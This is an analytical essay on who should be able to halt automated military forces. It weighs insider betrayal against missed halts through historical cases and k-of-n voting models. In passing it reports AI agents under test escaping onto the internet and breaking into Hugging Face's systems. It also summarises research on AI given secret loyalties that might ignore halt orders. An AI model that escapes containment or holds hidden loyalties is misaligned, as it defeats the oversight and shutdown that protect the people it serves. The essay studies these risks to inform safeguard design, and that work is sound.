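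On 25 December the senior advisers in Kabul were ordered to prevent Afghan units from acting against the Soviet forces that were about to land. The fullest account is Liakhovsky's *Inside the Soviet Invasion of Afghanistan and the Seizure of Kabul* (2007), a history by a former Soviet General Staff officer. Advisers and specialists attached to the air defences took control of all the anti-aircraft equipment and ammunition stores, and temporarily disabled several anti-aircraft installations by removing their sights and firing locks. Grau describes them as "physically locking" the weapons instead, which may be a different translation of the same Russian phrase.

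The advisers had access to the guns, so they could sabotage them without having authority to command them or needing any Afghan to obey a treacherous order. Neither account mentions anyone trying to reverse the sabotage. Over the next 47 hours, Soviet transport aircraft made 343 flights into Kabul and nearby Bagram, and the Afghan air defences did not interfere. One aircraft crashed into a mountain, killing all 44 people aboard.

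The airlift would probably have succeeded without the sabotage. Amin had asked for Soviet troops, and on the day the airlift began, the commander of the invading army met the Afghan General Staff's head of operations to coordinate the deployment, so few gun crews had any reason to shoot. "We had no idea that the Russians would attack us," an Afghan named Faqir, who later spent ten years in prison, told RFE/RL (2019). Removing the sights mainly guarded against a crew acting by itself, or Amin discovering the plan while the aircraft were still landing.

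The planners of the 27 December attack on Amin's palace intended to disable some defences by force rather than through advisers. An anti-aircraft regiment on high ground nearby had twelve heavy guns and sixteen machine guns that could also fire at troops on the ground. Engineers were to blow these up while grenade launchers kept the crews away, and twelve men were to seize three dug-in tanks. A KGB general also wanted the Soviet adviser to the palace guard's commander to get the guard reduced, but the adviser refused because, according to Grau, he thought the request would make the Afghans more suspicious.

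Soviet advisers may also have tricked some Afghan tank crews into removing their batteries, supposedly for winter maintenance, but this popular story is usually told with too little evidence. Liakhovsky and Grau mention air defences and ammunition, but not tanks, when they describe the advisers' orders. The plan to capture the three tanks by force also suggests that the Soviet command did not count on every tank near the palace being disabled.

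The Soviet planners also planned to keep Amin from calling for help. The signal for the assault was to be an explosion in a cable shaft that carried the international telephone lines and the links to Afghan military units. Two Afghan tank brigades were based near the city, and a single call might have brought them to the palace. Sabotaging weapons made the landing safer, but the attackers also needed to cut off Amin, the one person who could have ordered the rest of the army to fight.

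### Crimea, March 2014

Rear Admiral Denys Berezovsky became commander of Ukraine's navy on 1 March 2014, when Russian forces without insignia were already taking over Crimea. He had led Ukraine's part in joint exercises with the United States, and colleagues considered him capable and pro-Western, according to *Berezovskyi Denys Valentynovych*, a page on the Ukrainian website Virtual museum of Russian aggression. The next evening he appeared beside Sergei Aksyonov, Crimea's Russian-backed leader, and swore to obey him.

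*Russia moves into Ukraine navy HQ in Crimea after naval chief defects* (Stack, 2014) reports that about 100 pro-Russian demonstrators surrounded the Ukrainian naval headquarters in Sevastopol and that the city authorities cut off its electricity. According to unconfirmed reports, leaders of Russia's Black Sea Fleet came to the headquarters in the morning and Berezovsky left with them to negotiate. A retired officer in contact with the staff inside thought Berezovsky had been afraid that the Russians would storm the building. *Ukraine fires naval commander who defected to Russia* (Channel 4 News, 2014) quotes an official of Ukraine's Security Council, who told reporters that Berezovsky "declined to offer resistance and laid down his weapons".

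His motive is still unclear. Prosecutors opened a treason case against him, and in April he became deputy commander of the Black Sea Fleet, apparently as a reward. Russia could have rewarded him this way whether it had recruited him long before or won him over that day. The demonstrators had been calling him a potential war criminal for allegedly ordering his units to shoot to kill. If he did, he may still have intended to fight a few hours before he changed sides.

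Berezovsky had genuine authority when he defected, but it had little effect. Stack cited media reports that he ordered Ukraine's only marine battalion, at Feodosia on the Crimean coast, to surrender, and that it refused. He also tried to persuade officers in person to break their oath. Officers at the headquarters told Stack that they would stay loyal, but one sailor there said he would happily join the Russian fleet, which paid US$400 a month compared with his US$100.

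Kyiv dismissed Berezovsky on the evening he defected and put Admiral Serhiy Hayduk in charge. Berezovsky had held the post for little more than a day. His quick replacement limited the confusion but did not save the base. Russian forces entered the naval headquarters on 3 March, and by then the marines at Feodosia were negotiating with them.

A loyal commander could probably not have held Crimea. The navy had one submarine, a handful of smaller warships and one frigate, which was in Cyprus. Russia already controlled most of the peninsula. He might have got more ships away or kept some bases going for longer. Russia annexed Crimea later that month.

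### Orders compared with sabotage

| Case | Authority and route | Who complied | Who objected, and when | Likely result otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quisling, Norway | None; national radio | Not even all his ministers | Parliament within hours; king and government within two days | Possibly a settlement with Germany |
| Laurantzon, Trondheim | Division commander; direct orders | Depots gave up their weapons | A governor and two colonels; removal after 18 days | Some mobilisation around the city |
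| Smith-Johannsen, Horten | Naval district commander; order to the district | Rauer fort | A correction, too late for Rauer | Rauer might have beaten the landing party |
| Dzúr, Czechoslovakia | Defence minister; chain of command | The whole army | Nobody able to overrule him | The same occupation with more deaths |
| Soviet advisers, Kabul | Trusted access; work on the guns | No Afghan obedience needed | No known objection | The airlift probably lands anyway |
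| Berezovsky, Crimea | Navy commander for a day; orders and persuasion | Some sailors willing; marines reportedly refused | Kyiv, the same evening | Russia probably takes Crimea anyway |

These four cases were hand-picked, and they are well known partly because of the alleged betrayals. If a colleague quietly stopped a disloyal officer somewhere else, historians may never have heard of it. The invaders were also far stronger than the defenders in every case, which makes it hard to blame any defeat on one person and gave honest officials a reason to surrender too. The cases are therefore weak evidence about how often insiders decide a war, but better evidence about how an order to stop spreads through a force, because its spread depends less on the sender's motive.

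Stand-down orders worked best when they came from someone with a real office and nobody senior contradicted them in time. Dzúr had both advantages. Quisling had a radio station but no office, and the king and government answered him within two days. Borgersrud disputes the usual view that Quisling had almost no followers among Norwegian officers, so some officers may have been tempted to obey him. Berezovsky held a real office but made his treachery obvious by swearing an oath to the other side in front of cameras. The marines might have found it harder to refuse him if he had stayed at his desk and ordered them to hold fire while talks continued.

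An automated weapon would not have detected Berezovsky's oath, so it would have kept accepting his signature until someone in Kyiv cancelled his key, and even Kyiv's quick response took hours.

How quickly a rival authority must countermand a halt order depends on what the order interrupts. Norway's government had about two days to answer Quisling because mobilisation was slow. The correction to the Horten order had to reach Rauer before the garrison laid down its arms, but it did not. With machines that stop within seconds, a countermanding order would almost always come too late to prevent the freeze.

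Sabotage is slower to arrange because it takes many people. In Kabul the advisers had to be at the guns and ammunition stores, and each could have made a mistake, warned an Afghan friend or refused, as the adviser to the palace guard did. To use invented numbers, suppose an enemy needs one saboteur at each of 20 missile batteries, and each saboteur has a 2% chance of giving the plot away beforehand. If the risks are independent, the chance that all 20 keep the secret is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. With 50 batteries it falls to 36%. A single holder of halt authority with the same 2% risk would have a 98% chance of keeping the secret, however many batteries there were.

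The Soviet Union had an unusually easy time finding the many people it needed to disarm the Afghan forces, because its officers already worked inside them with the government's approval. Few states give a likely enemy that kind of access. But an enemy who recruits someone with halt authority over an automated force would not need saboteurs at the guns or crews willing to obey. This is a projection from human armies, and it holds only if the machines accept every valid order and one person can send the order to halt.

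Automation would also remove some of the weaknesses that helped Germany in 1940. A machine at Bolærne would have carried out the order to fire, and one at Agdenes would not have needed someone to bring up its ammunition at night. In Norway, dozens of officers could each let part of the invasion through by hesitating. A well-designed automated force might depend on only a few people, but any one of them could do much more damage than Jacobsen did at Agdenes.

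A false halt may also be easier to undo than a surrender, since the garrison at Rauer could not take up its weapons again after it had surrendered to the Germans. This holds only while the defender still has the halted weapons. The guns at Agdenes were firing at Germany's enemies within two days of their surrender, so a halted weapon also needs a safeguard against enemy use, such as keys that expire or a firing system that its own side can lock remotely.

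## Weighing a false halt against a halt that never comes

If a state let nobody halt its weapons, no insider could disarm it by halting them, but it also couldn't stop them if they malfunctioned, risked starting a war by mistake or were used by a leader against the country. Most real safeguards are less drastic but involve a smaller version of the same trade-off, because anything that slows a traitor with halt authority may also slow an honest officer.

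### What a halt can prevent

Malfunction is the most ordinary danger. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries, which can identify and engage targets with little human input, mistook two friendly aircraft for missiles. They shot down a British Tornado on 23 March and a U.S. Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing all three airmen aboard. Halting every Patriot after the first mistake would have prevented the second, but it would also have shut down a defense against the missiles Iraq was firing at the time.

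A halt often has to come before anyone understands the fault. Perez describes a comparable civilian case from July 2026, when about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the open internet. About 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. A rule requiring a diagnosis first could have let the intrusion continue for those four days.

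The power to halt also protects against accidental war. On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at an early-warning centre near Moscow when satellites reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. He told his superiors it was a false alarm, because he reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles and he distrusted the new satellite system. He was right, as the satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds.

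Petrov had no authority to launch or halt anything, and his superiors might have reached the same conclusion without him, so nobody can show that he prevented a war. He later admitted that he had not been sure. If the attack had been real, his report would have delayed the Soviet response, which is what an American agent in his position would have wanted. An honest officer or a traitor could have made the same report, and a rule strict enough to stop the traitor would probably have stopped Petrov too.

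The third danger is a leader who uses automated forces against the country. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 paper for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that seizing power has always required the cooperation of many people, any of whom could refuse. In Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building for the leaders of a coup. If machines replace those people, that check disappears. They warn that a head of state could openly make military AI loyal to one person, or that someone involved in building it could give it a secret loyalty that is hard to detect.

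An independent official with halt authority could restore some of this lost check by freezing the machines when the leader orders them to surround parliament. This is a projection, since nobody has yet attempted a coup with an automated force. An official whom the leader appoints and can dismiss within the hour offers little protection, and machines with a secret loyalty might ignore the halt order.

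Halt authority could even help the plotters. Davidson and his co-authors note that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A plotter with halt authority could freeze every unit except the few loyal to the coup. Because halt authority can either stop a coup or help one succeed, a state worried about coups has reason to give it to more than one institution.

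### How often people fail to stop machines

In civilian life, people often fail to stop a machine when they have the power to. Airlines require pilots to abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, but pilots do so only about 3% of the time, according to figures cited by Perez. Most unstable approaches probably end in a safe landing, which teaches pilots to carry on. The operators of an automated force might learn the same habit from a long series of harmless faults.

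Perez also coded 1,213 incidents of harm from AI and found no stop in roughly 80% of them. That figure exaggerates the problem, because a database of harms omits cases where somebody stopped the system in time. Among incidents where a stop was possible in principle but absent, physical harms mostly involved systems that nobody had the technical means to stop, while in cases of fraud or misinformation somebody usually had the means but no clear authority to use them. Granting an officer halt authority would solve only the lack of authority.

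Fear of false stops can prevent necessary ones. Washington's transit authority at first kept quiet about the emergency buttons on its escalators because it worried that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It put up prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

People may not press a stop button just because it is marked. In February 2026 a man fell at the foot of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. The stop button was marked, but riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing it, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign urging people to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. Two accidents prove little, but they suggest that people need encouragement as well as permission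 to stop a machine.

### Is the insider threat overrated?

An enemy that plans an invasion around one official takes a large risk. The official may lose their nerve, fall ill or be off duty on the day. Worse, the official may be a double agent. During the Second World War, the Germans trusted a Spaniard named Juan Pujol as their best spy in Britain, but he was working for the British. He told Berlin that the Normandy landings were a diversion, and Germany kept strong forces near Calais waiting for an invasion that never came. An officer at the strait who was secretly loyal to their own state could likewise lure the enemy fleet into a fully active defence.

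Suppose, for illustration, that the enemy's fleet has a 40% chance of winning against a working defence, 80% if the officer freezes it and 10% if the officer has betrayed the plan. If the enemy relies on the officer and thinks the officer is genuine with probability *r*, it estimates its chance of winning as 0.8*r* + 0.1(1 − *r*). A cautious government that attacks only if its chance of success is at least 70% needs *r* to be at least 86%. A reckless one that would have attacked anyway gains from relying on the officer once *r* is above 43%. An insider is therefore most valuable to an enemy that would not otherwise attack, but such an enemy also needs the most trust in the officer.

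The enemy can reduce the risk by waiting to see whether the halt happens. In the strait example, the fleet sails only after the drones have flown home, so a double agent would have to stage a convincing halt to trick the enemy. Waiting works better for a missile raid than for a slow sea crossing.

An enemy might still use an insider even if it could jam the force or bomb its headquarters, which may be simpler. Bombing would make it obvious that a war had begun, whereas colleagues may mistake an insider's halt for a fault, and an enemy can use jamming and an insider together. Recruitment is also inexpensive, judging by what the Taiwanese colonel on Kinmen was paid, so an enemy could approach several people with halt authority and still prepare an attack that did not depend on them.

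The doubts about reliability are therefore stronger than the argument from cost, and they will probably make attempts rare. Rare attempts can still matter if one success decides a war. An insider halt with a 0.1% chance of happening each year has about a 5% chance of happening at least once in fifty years, which is a substantial risk if it could end the state's independence. But an accidental war could also do that, so the size of the possible loss does not by itself justify making the force harder to halt.

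### The fifth-column scare of 1940

States have overestimated treachery before. The term *fifth column* comes from the Spanish Civil War, when a Nationalist general supposedly boasted that four columns were advancing on Madrid and a fifth was waiting inside the city, though nobody has found the original statement. After Germany overran much of western Europe in 1940, many people in the Allied countries attributed its victories to a secret army of saboteurs and sympathisers. *The Fifth Column in World War II* (Loeffel, 2015) found that British newspapers that year gave "fifth column" as much coverage as "Blitzkrieg".

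The Dutch historian Louis de Jong examined these stories in the 1950s. He found limited, uncoordinated help for the Germans in countries with large ethnic German populations, but concluded that people had grossly exaggerated its importance. The German planning documents for the campaign in France contained no reference to a fifth column. Officers such as Laurantzon at Trondheim did help the invaders, but they were not part of a hidden army.

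De Jong admitted that more had happened than anyone could prove afterwards. But he argued, in a passage quoted in Vlekke's (1954) Dutch review of the book, that even multiplying the known cases by some factor would not produce anything close to the fifth column people had imagined. The historian Jan Romein objected that a lack of evidence does not prove that nothing happened. Vlekke thought de Jong had allowed for this and had convincingly ruled out large-scale treachery, though historians could still reasonably disagree about many individual cases.

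De Jong's findings are good evidence against vast conspiracies, but a false halt requires only one insider, so the individual cases are the ones that matter for halt authority. The scare is more useful as evidence of how governments behave when they suspect treachery.

In early May 1940 the British chiefs of staff reasoned that if no subversion had been detected in Britain, this showed how secret the fifth column was. On that reasoning, no evidence could have reassured them. The home secretary, John Anderson, was more careful. He questioned Dutch officers and a British diplomat who had served in the Netherlands, and concluded that refugees and Dutch civilians had given the German army little or no help. He also asked MI5, the security service, whether British fascists belonged to a fifth column, and it could produce no evidence that they did.

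Anderson's caution ended with the defeat in France. By the end of June Britain had interned 27,000 enemy aliens and 1,335 British citizens, and more internments followed. The public sent in so many reports that MI5 was "near to breaking down completely", according to an official historian quoted by Loeffel. Winston Churchill dismissed its chief for not doing enough to find the fifth column. The intelligence services went through the reports and could not substantiate any subversion. In August Churchill told parliament that he had always thought the danger was exaggerated in Britain.

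The suspicion also led to deaths elsewhere. On 20 May 1940, in the French town of Abbeville, soldiers guarding a group of prisoners from Belgium feared that the advancing Germans would free them, and killed 21 of them without trial. Four of the dead had been working for Germany and two more belonged to movements that later collaborated, but the others included Jews, communists and a woman whom the Belgian authorities had mistakenly arrested instead of her son-in-law. The killing ended when a lieutenant arrived and ordered the soldiers to stop.

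The United States detained more than 110,000 people of Japanese origin in 1942. In Australia, people suspected Jewish refugees of working for the Nazis, and one citizen of Ballarat reported the state police department as fifth columnists. Loeffel finds that such accusations mostly followed existing prejudices. A state that searched for disloyal officers among those with halt authority after a suspicious halt might do the same, and suspend people for their ancestry or politics rather than their actions. If those officers were loyal, fewer people would be left to stop a malfunction. Investigators overwhelmed by accusations, as MI5 was, would also have less time to find a real insider.

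Blaming traitors can also hide other causes. The Dutch national library's *May days 1940* explains that for years the Dutch largely blamed their defeat on mythical fifth columnists and German breaches of the laws of war. A later history by de Jong shocked the public by pointing to the poor state of the country's defences. After an unexplained halt, a government certain of treason might likewise overlook a software fault that could halt the force again.

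### General Milley and the fear of a treason charge

An honest holder of halt authority has to consider that a mistaken halt will look like treason if the enemy benefits from it. General Mark Milley never halted a force, but he was accused of treason for acting to avoid a war.

Milley was chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the highest-ranking officer in the American armed forces, when he telephoned his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, on 30 October 2020 and 8 January 2021. Before the first call, American intelligence suggested that China feared an American attack. The second call came two days after supporters of President Donald Trump stormed the Capitol. According to *Peril*, a 2021 book by the journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa, Milley assured Li that the United States was not about to attack and said he would call ahead if that changed. The book also reports that on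 8 January he told officers in the Pentagon's command centre to involve him in any order to launch nuclear weapons.

Milley's defenders believe he prevented a dangerous misunderstanding. He told the Senate in September 2021 that such calls were part of his duties and that he had coordinated them with the defence secretary's office. He said he had told the secretary of state and the White House chief of staff about the second call soon after it ended. He also testified that he was only making sure everyone understood the procedure for nuclear orders, and that he knew he was not in the chain of command.

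Milley's critics say he went behind the president's back to reassure a rival. Christopher Miller, the acting defence secretary at the time of the second call, said he had not authorised it. If Milley meant his promise to call ahead literally, he was offering to give up the advantage of surprise. If officers had believed they needed his approval for a nuclear launch, he would have gained a veto that the law did not give him.

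Other officials were on Milley's calls with Li, and Milley reported on the calls afterwards, which is evidence against a secret betrayal. His promise to call Li before any attack is harder to defend, unless it was only meant to persuade Li that no attack was coming. It is more reasonable to ask whether Milley exceeded his authority than whether he committed treason, and no prosecutor has charged him with either.

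The accusation still had consequences for Milley. Trump called his conduct treasonous and wrote in 2023 that in earlier times the punishment would have been death. On his last day in office, in January 2025, President Joe Biden pardoned Milley before any charges were brought. Within days the new defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, withdrew Milley's security clearance and bodyguards and ordered a review of his conduct. An officer watching this might conclude that their safety after a disputed decision would depend on who won the next election.

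The case does not show how much such fears deter people, because Milley made his calls before anyone accused him. A simple model shows how strong the effect could be. A self-interested officer who expects to suffer nine times as much personally for a mistaken halt as for failing to order a necessary one will wait until they are 90% sure that the halt is needed. If the two mistakes are equally harmful to the country, it would be better for the country if the officer acted once they were 50% sure.

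Civilian law has ways to narrow this gap. The byelaws on London's railways punish people who activate an emergency system "without reasonable cause", so an honest mistake need not be an offence. Perez also describes an American Supreme Court case, *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall*, that recognised a worker's right to refuse a task they reasonably believe could kill or seriously injure them. Under a similar standard for halt orders, the officer would be judged on what they knew at the time. This would give some protection to an insider with a plausible explanation, but they could still be charged with treason if investigators found payments or contact with the enemy.

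### A decision rule

A safeguard against insiders is worth having if it prevents more harm than it causes. In symbols, the condition is

*b* · *D* · *s* > *a* · *H* · *t*

Here *b* is the yearly chance that an insider orders a halt, *D* is the harm such a halt does, and *s* is the share of insider halts that the safeguard blocks. The variable *a* is the yearly chance that a halt is needed, *H* is the harm if it doesn't happen, and *t* is the share of honest halts that the safeguard blocks.

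Suppose the yearly chance of an insider halt (*b*) is 0.1%, the yearly chance that an honest halt is needed (*a*) is 1%, and a false halt and a missing one would each cause the same harm, *D*. A safeguard that stops 90% of insider halts prevents an expected loss of 0.09% of *D* a year. If it also blocks 5% of honest halts, it causes an expected loss of 0.05% of *D*, so it is worth having. If it blocks 10%, that loss rises to 0.1% and the state would be better off without it. The break-even point is only 9% because honest halts are needed ten times as often as insiders attempt false ones.

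The break-even point moves a long way when the assumptions change:

| Invented case | Largest share of honest halts the safeguard can block and still break even |
|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 9% |
| Safeguard stops only half of insider halts | 5% |
| Insider halts three times as likely | 27% |
| Insider halt ten times as harmful as a missed halt | 90% |
| Missed halt ten times as harmful as an insider halt | 0.9% |

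The rule should also account for delay. If a check never refuses an honest halt but takes so long that half the harm has already happened, the effect is the same as blocking half of all honest halts. *s* should count only the harm that the enemy cannot inflict another way. If the safeguard stops 90% of insider halts, but in a third of those cases the enemy does the same damage by jamming, the useful figure is 60%. A safeguard that also catches accidental false halts is worth more than the rule indicates.

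Nobody knows the real values. There is no known insider halt of an automated force from which to estimate *b*, and the lack of cases proves little because such forces are so new. Even if states had operated them for a combined hundred years without an insider halt, the usual statistical test could not rule out a yearly chance as high as 3%, thirty times the figure in the example. The harms are no easier to estimate, since either mistake might kill a few people or start a war.

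The other values are easier to study. Records of malfunctions and near misses, such as those the Senate's draft defence bill would require, could give a rough idea of how often halts are needed. Exercises could measure *s* and *t* by mixing genuine faults with simulated treachery and recording which halts get through. The results would make the safeguard look better than it is, because officers in an exercise do not fear a treason charge and their families are not hostages.

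Some choices do not depend on the unknown values. The automatic alert to a second headquarters is worth having at almost any value of *b*, because its *t* is close to zero, provided that holders don't find it intimidating. A rule that a second officer must approve each halt is harder to justify, because that officer may be asleep, out of contact or afraid of being blamed.

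## How many people it should take to halt and to restart

Requiring a second officer to approve each halt blocks fewer needed halts if any of several officers can give the approval. Suppose that in a crisis each officer is 1% likely to order a halt wrongly and 90% likely to order one that is needed. If two particular officers must agree, the chance of a false halt drops to 0.01%, but they miss 19% of needed halts because either one can block a halt by not acting. If any two out of five can order a halt, the chance of a false halt is still only about 0.1%, and they miss about one needed halt in 2,000. These figures are invented and assume that the officers decide independently, which real officers may not do.

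### Agreement among k of n holders

Under a *k-of-n* rule, the machines stop only when at least *k* of the *n* holders have sent the halt order. If each holder sends it with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of a halt is

*H*(*p*) = Σ C(*n*, *j*) · *p*ʲ · (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, added up from *j* = *k* to *j* = *n*

Each term is the chance that exactly *j* holders send the order. C(*n*, *j*) is the number of possible groups of *j* holders, *p*ʲ is the chance that everyone in one such group sends the order, and the last factor is the chance that nobody else does. Setting *p* to 1% gives the chance of a false halt. Setting it to 90% gives the chance that a needed halt goes through, and subtracting that from 100% gives the chance of a missed halt. If a halt takes two of five holders, the chance of a false halt is 1 − 0.99⁵ − 5 × 0.01 × 0.99⁴, or 0.098%.

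| Holders who must agree, out of five | False halt | Missed halt if each is 90% likely to act | Missed halt if each is 50% likely to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9% | 0.001% | 3.1% |
| 2 | 0.098% | 0.046% | 18.75% |
| 3 | 0.001% | 0.86% | 50% |
| 4 | below 0.00001% | 8.1% | 81% |
| 5 | below 0.00001% | 41% | 97% |

A single officer with sole halt authority would have a 1% chance of a false halt and a 10% chance of a missed one. Requiring two or three of five officers to agree makes both errors less likely. Letting any one of five halt the force makes missed halts very rare but false halts almost five times as likely as with a single officer.

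The last column is closer to wartime conditions, when an enemy may be jamming the radios and holders may fear blame. Under those conditions, a three-of-five rule misses half of the halts the force needs, which is no better than one officer acting alone. A two-of-five rule still misses fewer than 20% of them.

The rule also determines how many people an enemy has to corrupt. If a halt takes *k* of *n* votes, any *k* insiders can force a false halt, and *n* − *k* + 1 can block a needed one by not voting. The two numbers add up to *n* + 1, so raising one lowers the other. *Optimal system size for k-out-of-n systems with competing failure modes* (1991) gives the same pair of limits for equipment whose parts can fail in two opposite ways. With five holders and a two-vote rule, a foreign enemy needs two insiders to halt the force, while coup plotters need four to block a halt, and a four-vote rule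 reverses those numbers.

### From relays to committees

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, applied probability to majority votes in a 1785 essay. Engineers later used similar mathematics to design electrical circuits. A relay, which is an electrically operated switch, can fail by closing when it should stay open or by staying open when it should close. Moore and Shannon (1956), in *Reliable circuits using less reliable relays*, showed that enough relays in the right arrangement can make a circuit as reliable as its designer wants, however poor the individual relays are. They replaced each relay with a network of identical ones, as Drăgoi, Cowell and colleagues explain in *How Reliable are Compositions of Series and Parallel Networks Compared with Hammocks?*.

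Four relays can form two parallel branches with two relays in series on each, so that the circuit closes if both relays on either branch close. If each relay closes with probability *p*, the circuit closes with probability 1 − (1 − *p*²)². With the holders' figures, the chance of closing wrongly falls from 1% to 0.02%, and the chance of failing to close falls from 10% to 3.6%. A state could copy this by putting its four holders in pairs and letting either pair halt the force. Letting any two of the four halt it would miss fewer needed halts, about 0.4%, but a pair who sit in the same room can agree faster than two people who have to find each other.

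Voting has a weakness because the parts that count the votes are also unreliable, as Shannon (1958) points out in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*. The mathematician John von Neumann had to deal with this when he studied the same problem, and one of his solutions was to replace every wire with a bundle of wires. In Shannon's example, reducing the error rate from 1 in 200 to 1 in 10²⁰ took 60,000 times as many components.

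If a central server counts the holders' votes and then sends the machines a single order, whoever controls that server can halt the force alone, however many votes the rules require. A better design has each machine store all five holders' public keys and stop only when it has received valid orders from two of them. The person who updates the list of keys then needs watching too, because anyone who can add two false holders can also halt the force.

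Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, used the *k*-of-*n* formula to compare ways of making decisions in organisations. Their committees decide whether to accept business projects, and each member sometimes approves a bad project or rejects a good one. Requiring more votes reduces the first error and increases the second. Their rule for the best number of votes carries over to halts if a needed halt takes the place of a good project. Let *f* be the chance that a holder votes for a halt when none is needed, and *g* the chance when one is needed. The best *k* is the smallest number for which

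(*g*/*f*)ᵏ · ((1 − *g*)/(1 − *f*))ⁿ⁻ᵏ > *β*

The left side is the chance that exactly *k* holders vote to halt when a halt is needed, divided by the chance that exactly *k* do when it isn't. The threshold *β* is the chance that no halt is needed times the harm of a false halt, divided by the chance that one is needed times the harm of a missed halt. It depends on the same unknown harms as the earlier decision rule for safeguards.

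Suppose each of five holders has a 1% chance of voting to halt when no halt is needed and a 90% chance when one is. Exactly one vote is then about 107 times more likely when no halt is needed, so a lone voter is probably mistaken. Exactly two votes are about 8.3 times more likely when a halt is needed, and exactly three are about 7,400 times more likely. If a halt is as likely to be needed as not, and a false halt is as harmful as a missed one, *β* is 1 and the best rule is to require two votes. If a false halt is instead ten times as harmful, *β* is 10 and the best rule is to require three.

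When holders are only 50% likely to act, the best number of votes to require falls to one in the first case and two in the second. A colleague's silence is then weaker evidence against a halt, since it may only mean that the radio is dead. But a rule that requires fewer votes when communications are poor would help an enemy that has one insider and a jammer.

Sah and Stiglitz also consider delay, which is shortest in a committee whose members all examine a proposal at once and longest in a hierarchy where each level waits for the one below. A holder who wants a second vote should therefore be able to alert all the others at once instead of calling them in order of rank.

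The members of these committees all want the same outcome and differ only in judgement. That describes honest holders of halt authority, but not an insider paid to vote for a halt whatever the evidence.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even loyal holders will halt the force too often if any of them can do it alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe the general problem, in which several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each wants to take it only if it would do good. Their estimates of its value contain random errors, so the person who overestimates it most decides what happens. If each is wrong with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *N* acts wrongly is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, which is the *k*-of-*n* formula with *k* set to one.

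In one of their examples, the action does moderate harm, equal to the typical size of a person's error in judging it. One person would take the action about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person takes it is about half with four people and about 58% with five. A state that gives more officers halt authority so that one can always be reached also makes it more likely that one of them will misread the situation.

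The curse also works in reverse when everyone has to agree. If all five holders must approve a halt, the most doubtful one can block it, and the force keeps running when it should stop. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the veto in the UN Security Council. They suggest a majority vote as one remedy, because it follows the middle opinion instead of the most extreme one.

People who cannot communicate can reduce the curse by being more cautious. In another example in the paper, two people should each act only if the benefit looks greater than 0.54 times the typical error, and four people should each act only if it looks at least as large as the error. Following this advice would be risky for people who hold halt authority in a war, because if jamming has cut off three of the four, the fourth is deciding alone and should not hold back on the assumption that the others can act.

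Bostrom and colleagues admit that history seems to contain many lone dissenters who were right, though they add that people may remember the successes better than the failures. One of their examples is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret papers about the Vietnam War and would probably have lost a vote among the people with access to them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses the historical record against their argument. Stanislav Petrov's judgement in 1983 is a reason not to make dissent too difficult. But dissenters like Ellsberg did not have an enemy fleet waiting for them to act, so their record is weak evidence about how often one officer should be able to halt a force.

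### Holders who fail together

The very small numbers in the table depend on the holders making their mistakes independently. Suppose that half of each holder's 1% chance of wrongly voting to halt comes from a shared cause, such as a forged radar picture that deceives all five. The chance of a false halt is then 3.0% with one vote, 0.52% with two and 0.50% with three, and the three-vote figure is about 500 times the figure for independent mistakes. Requiring three votes instead of two then prevents almost no false halts, but it still makes missed halts almost 19 times as likely.

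A shared superior is the simplest cause of linked failures. If all five holders report to one general and follow orders, an enemy needs to corrupt only the general. Holders from different institutions are harder to control this way, but they may take longer to agree.

Shared beliefs can have the same effect. Officers who trained together may all think the island cannot be defended, and five people who read the same false intelligence report may all conclude that the approaching fleet is on exercise. In Czechoslovakia in 1968, the defence minister, the president and the party leadership all told the army not to fight. Requiring two or three of them to agree would have made no difference. They all faced the same overwhelming Soviet force, and a threat that frightens one person with halt authority may well frighten the others.

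Holders can also all miss a halt for the same reason. If there is a 5% chance that jamming cuts off all of them, the chance of a missed halt is at least 5% under any voting rule. Extra holders help only if they use different communication links, preferably from different places.

A larger group may also make each member less likely to act, as happened when riders at Davis station walked past the stop button while a man was choking. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a paper on vetoes over military uses of AI research, gives a simple formula for this effect. It divides responsibility equally among the people involved and assumes that each additional person has a 95% chance of coordinating with the others. With six people, only about 13% of the responsibility remains enforceable. The formula is assumed rather than measured, so it is weak evidence of how much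 committees weaken responsibility. But even if sharing authority reduced each holder's chance of acting from 90% to 70%, a rule requiring two of five holders to act would miss 3.1% of needed halts, up from 0.046% but still below the 10% that a single officer would miss.

### What it costs to buy several votes

If other officers can be bribed as cheaply as Colonel Hsiang was on Kinmen, the cost alone would not stop an enemy from buying a second or third vote. The greater obstacle is that every approach to an officer may expose the plot.

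Suppose a holder who receives an offer accepts it 10% of the time, refuses but keeps quiet 60% of the time, and reports it 30% of the time. The enemy approaches the five holders one after another until it has enough recruits, and the plot fails if anyone reports it. The chance of securing two recruits is 0.1² × (1 + 2 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.6² + 4 × 0.6³), where the four terms in parentheses cover the cases in which the second recruit accepts on the second, third, fourth or fifth approach.

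| Votes the enemy needs | Chance of securing them before anyone reports the plot |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23% |
| 2 | 4.1% |
| 3 | 0.5% |

With these invented figures, the second vote makes the plot five to six times harder. The model again treats the holders as independent, but a first recruit could weaken the protection by telling the enemy which colleagues are vulnerable or by trying to win them over, as Hsiang did.

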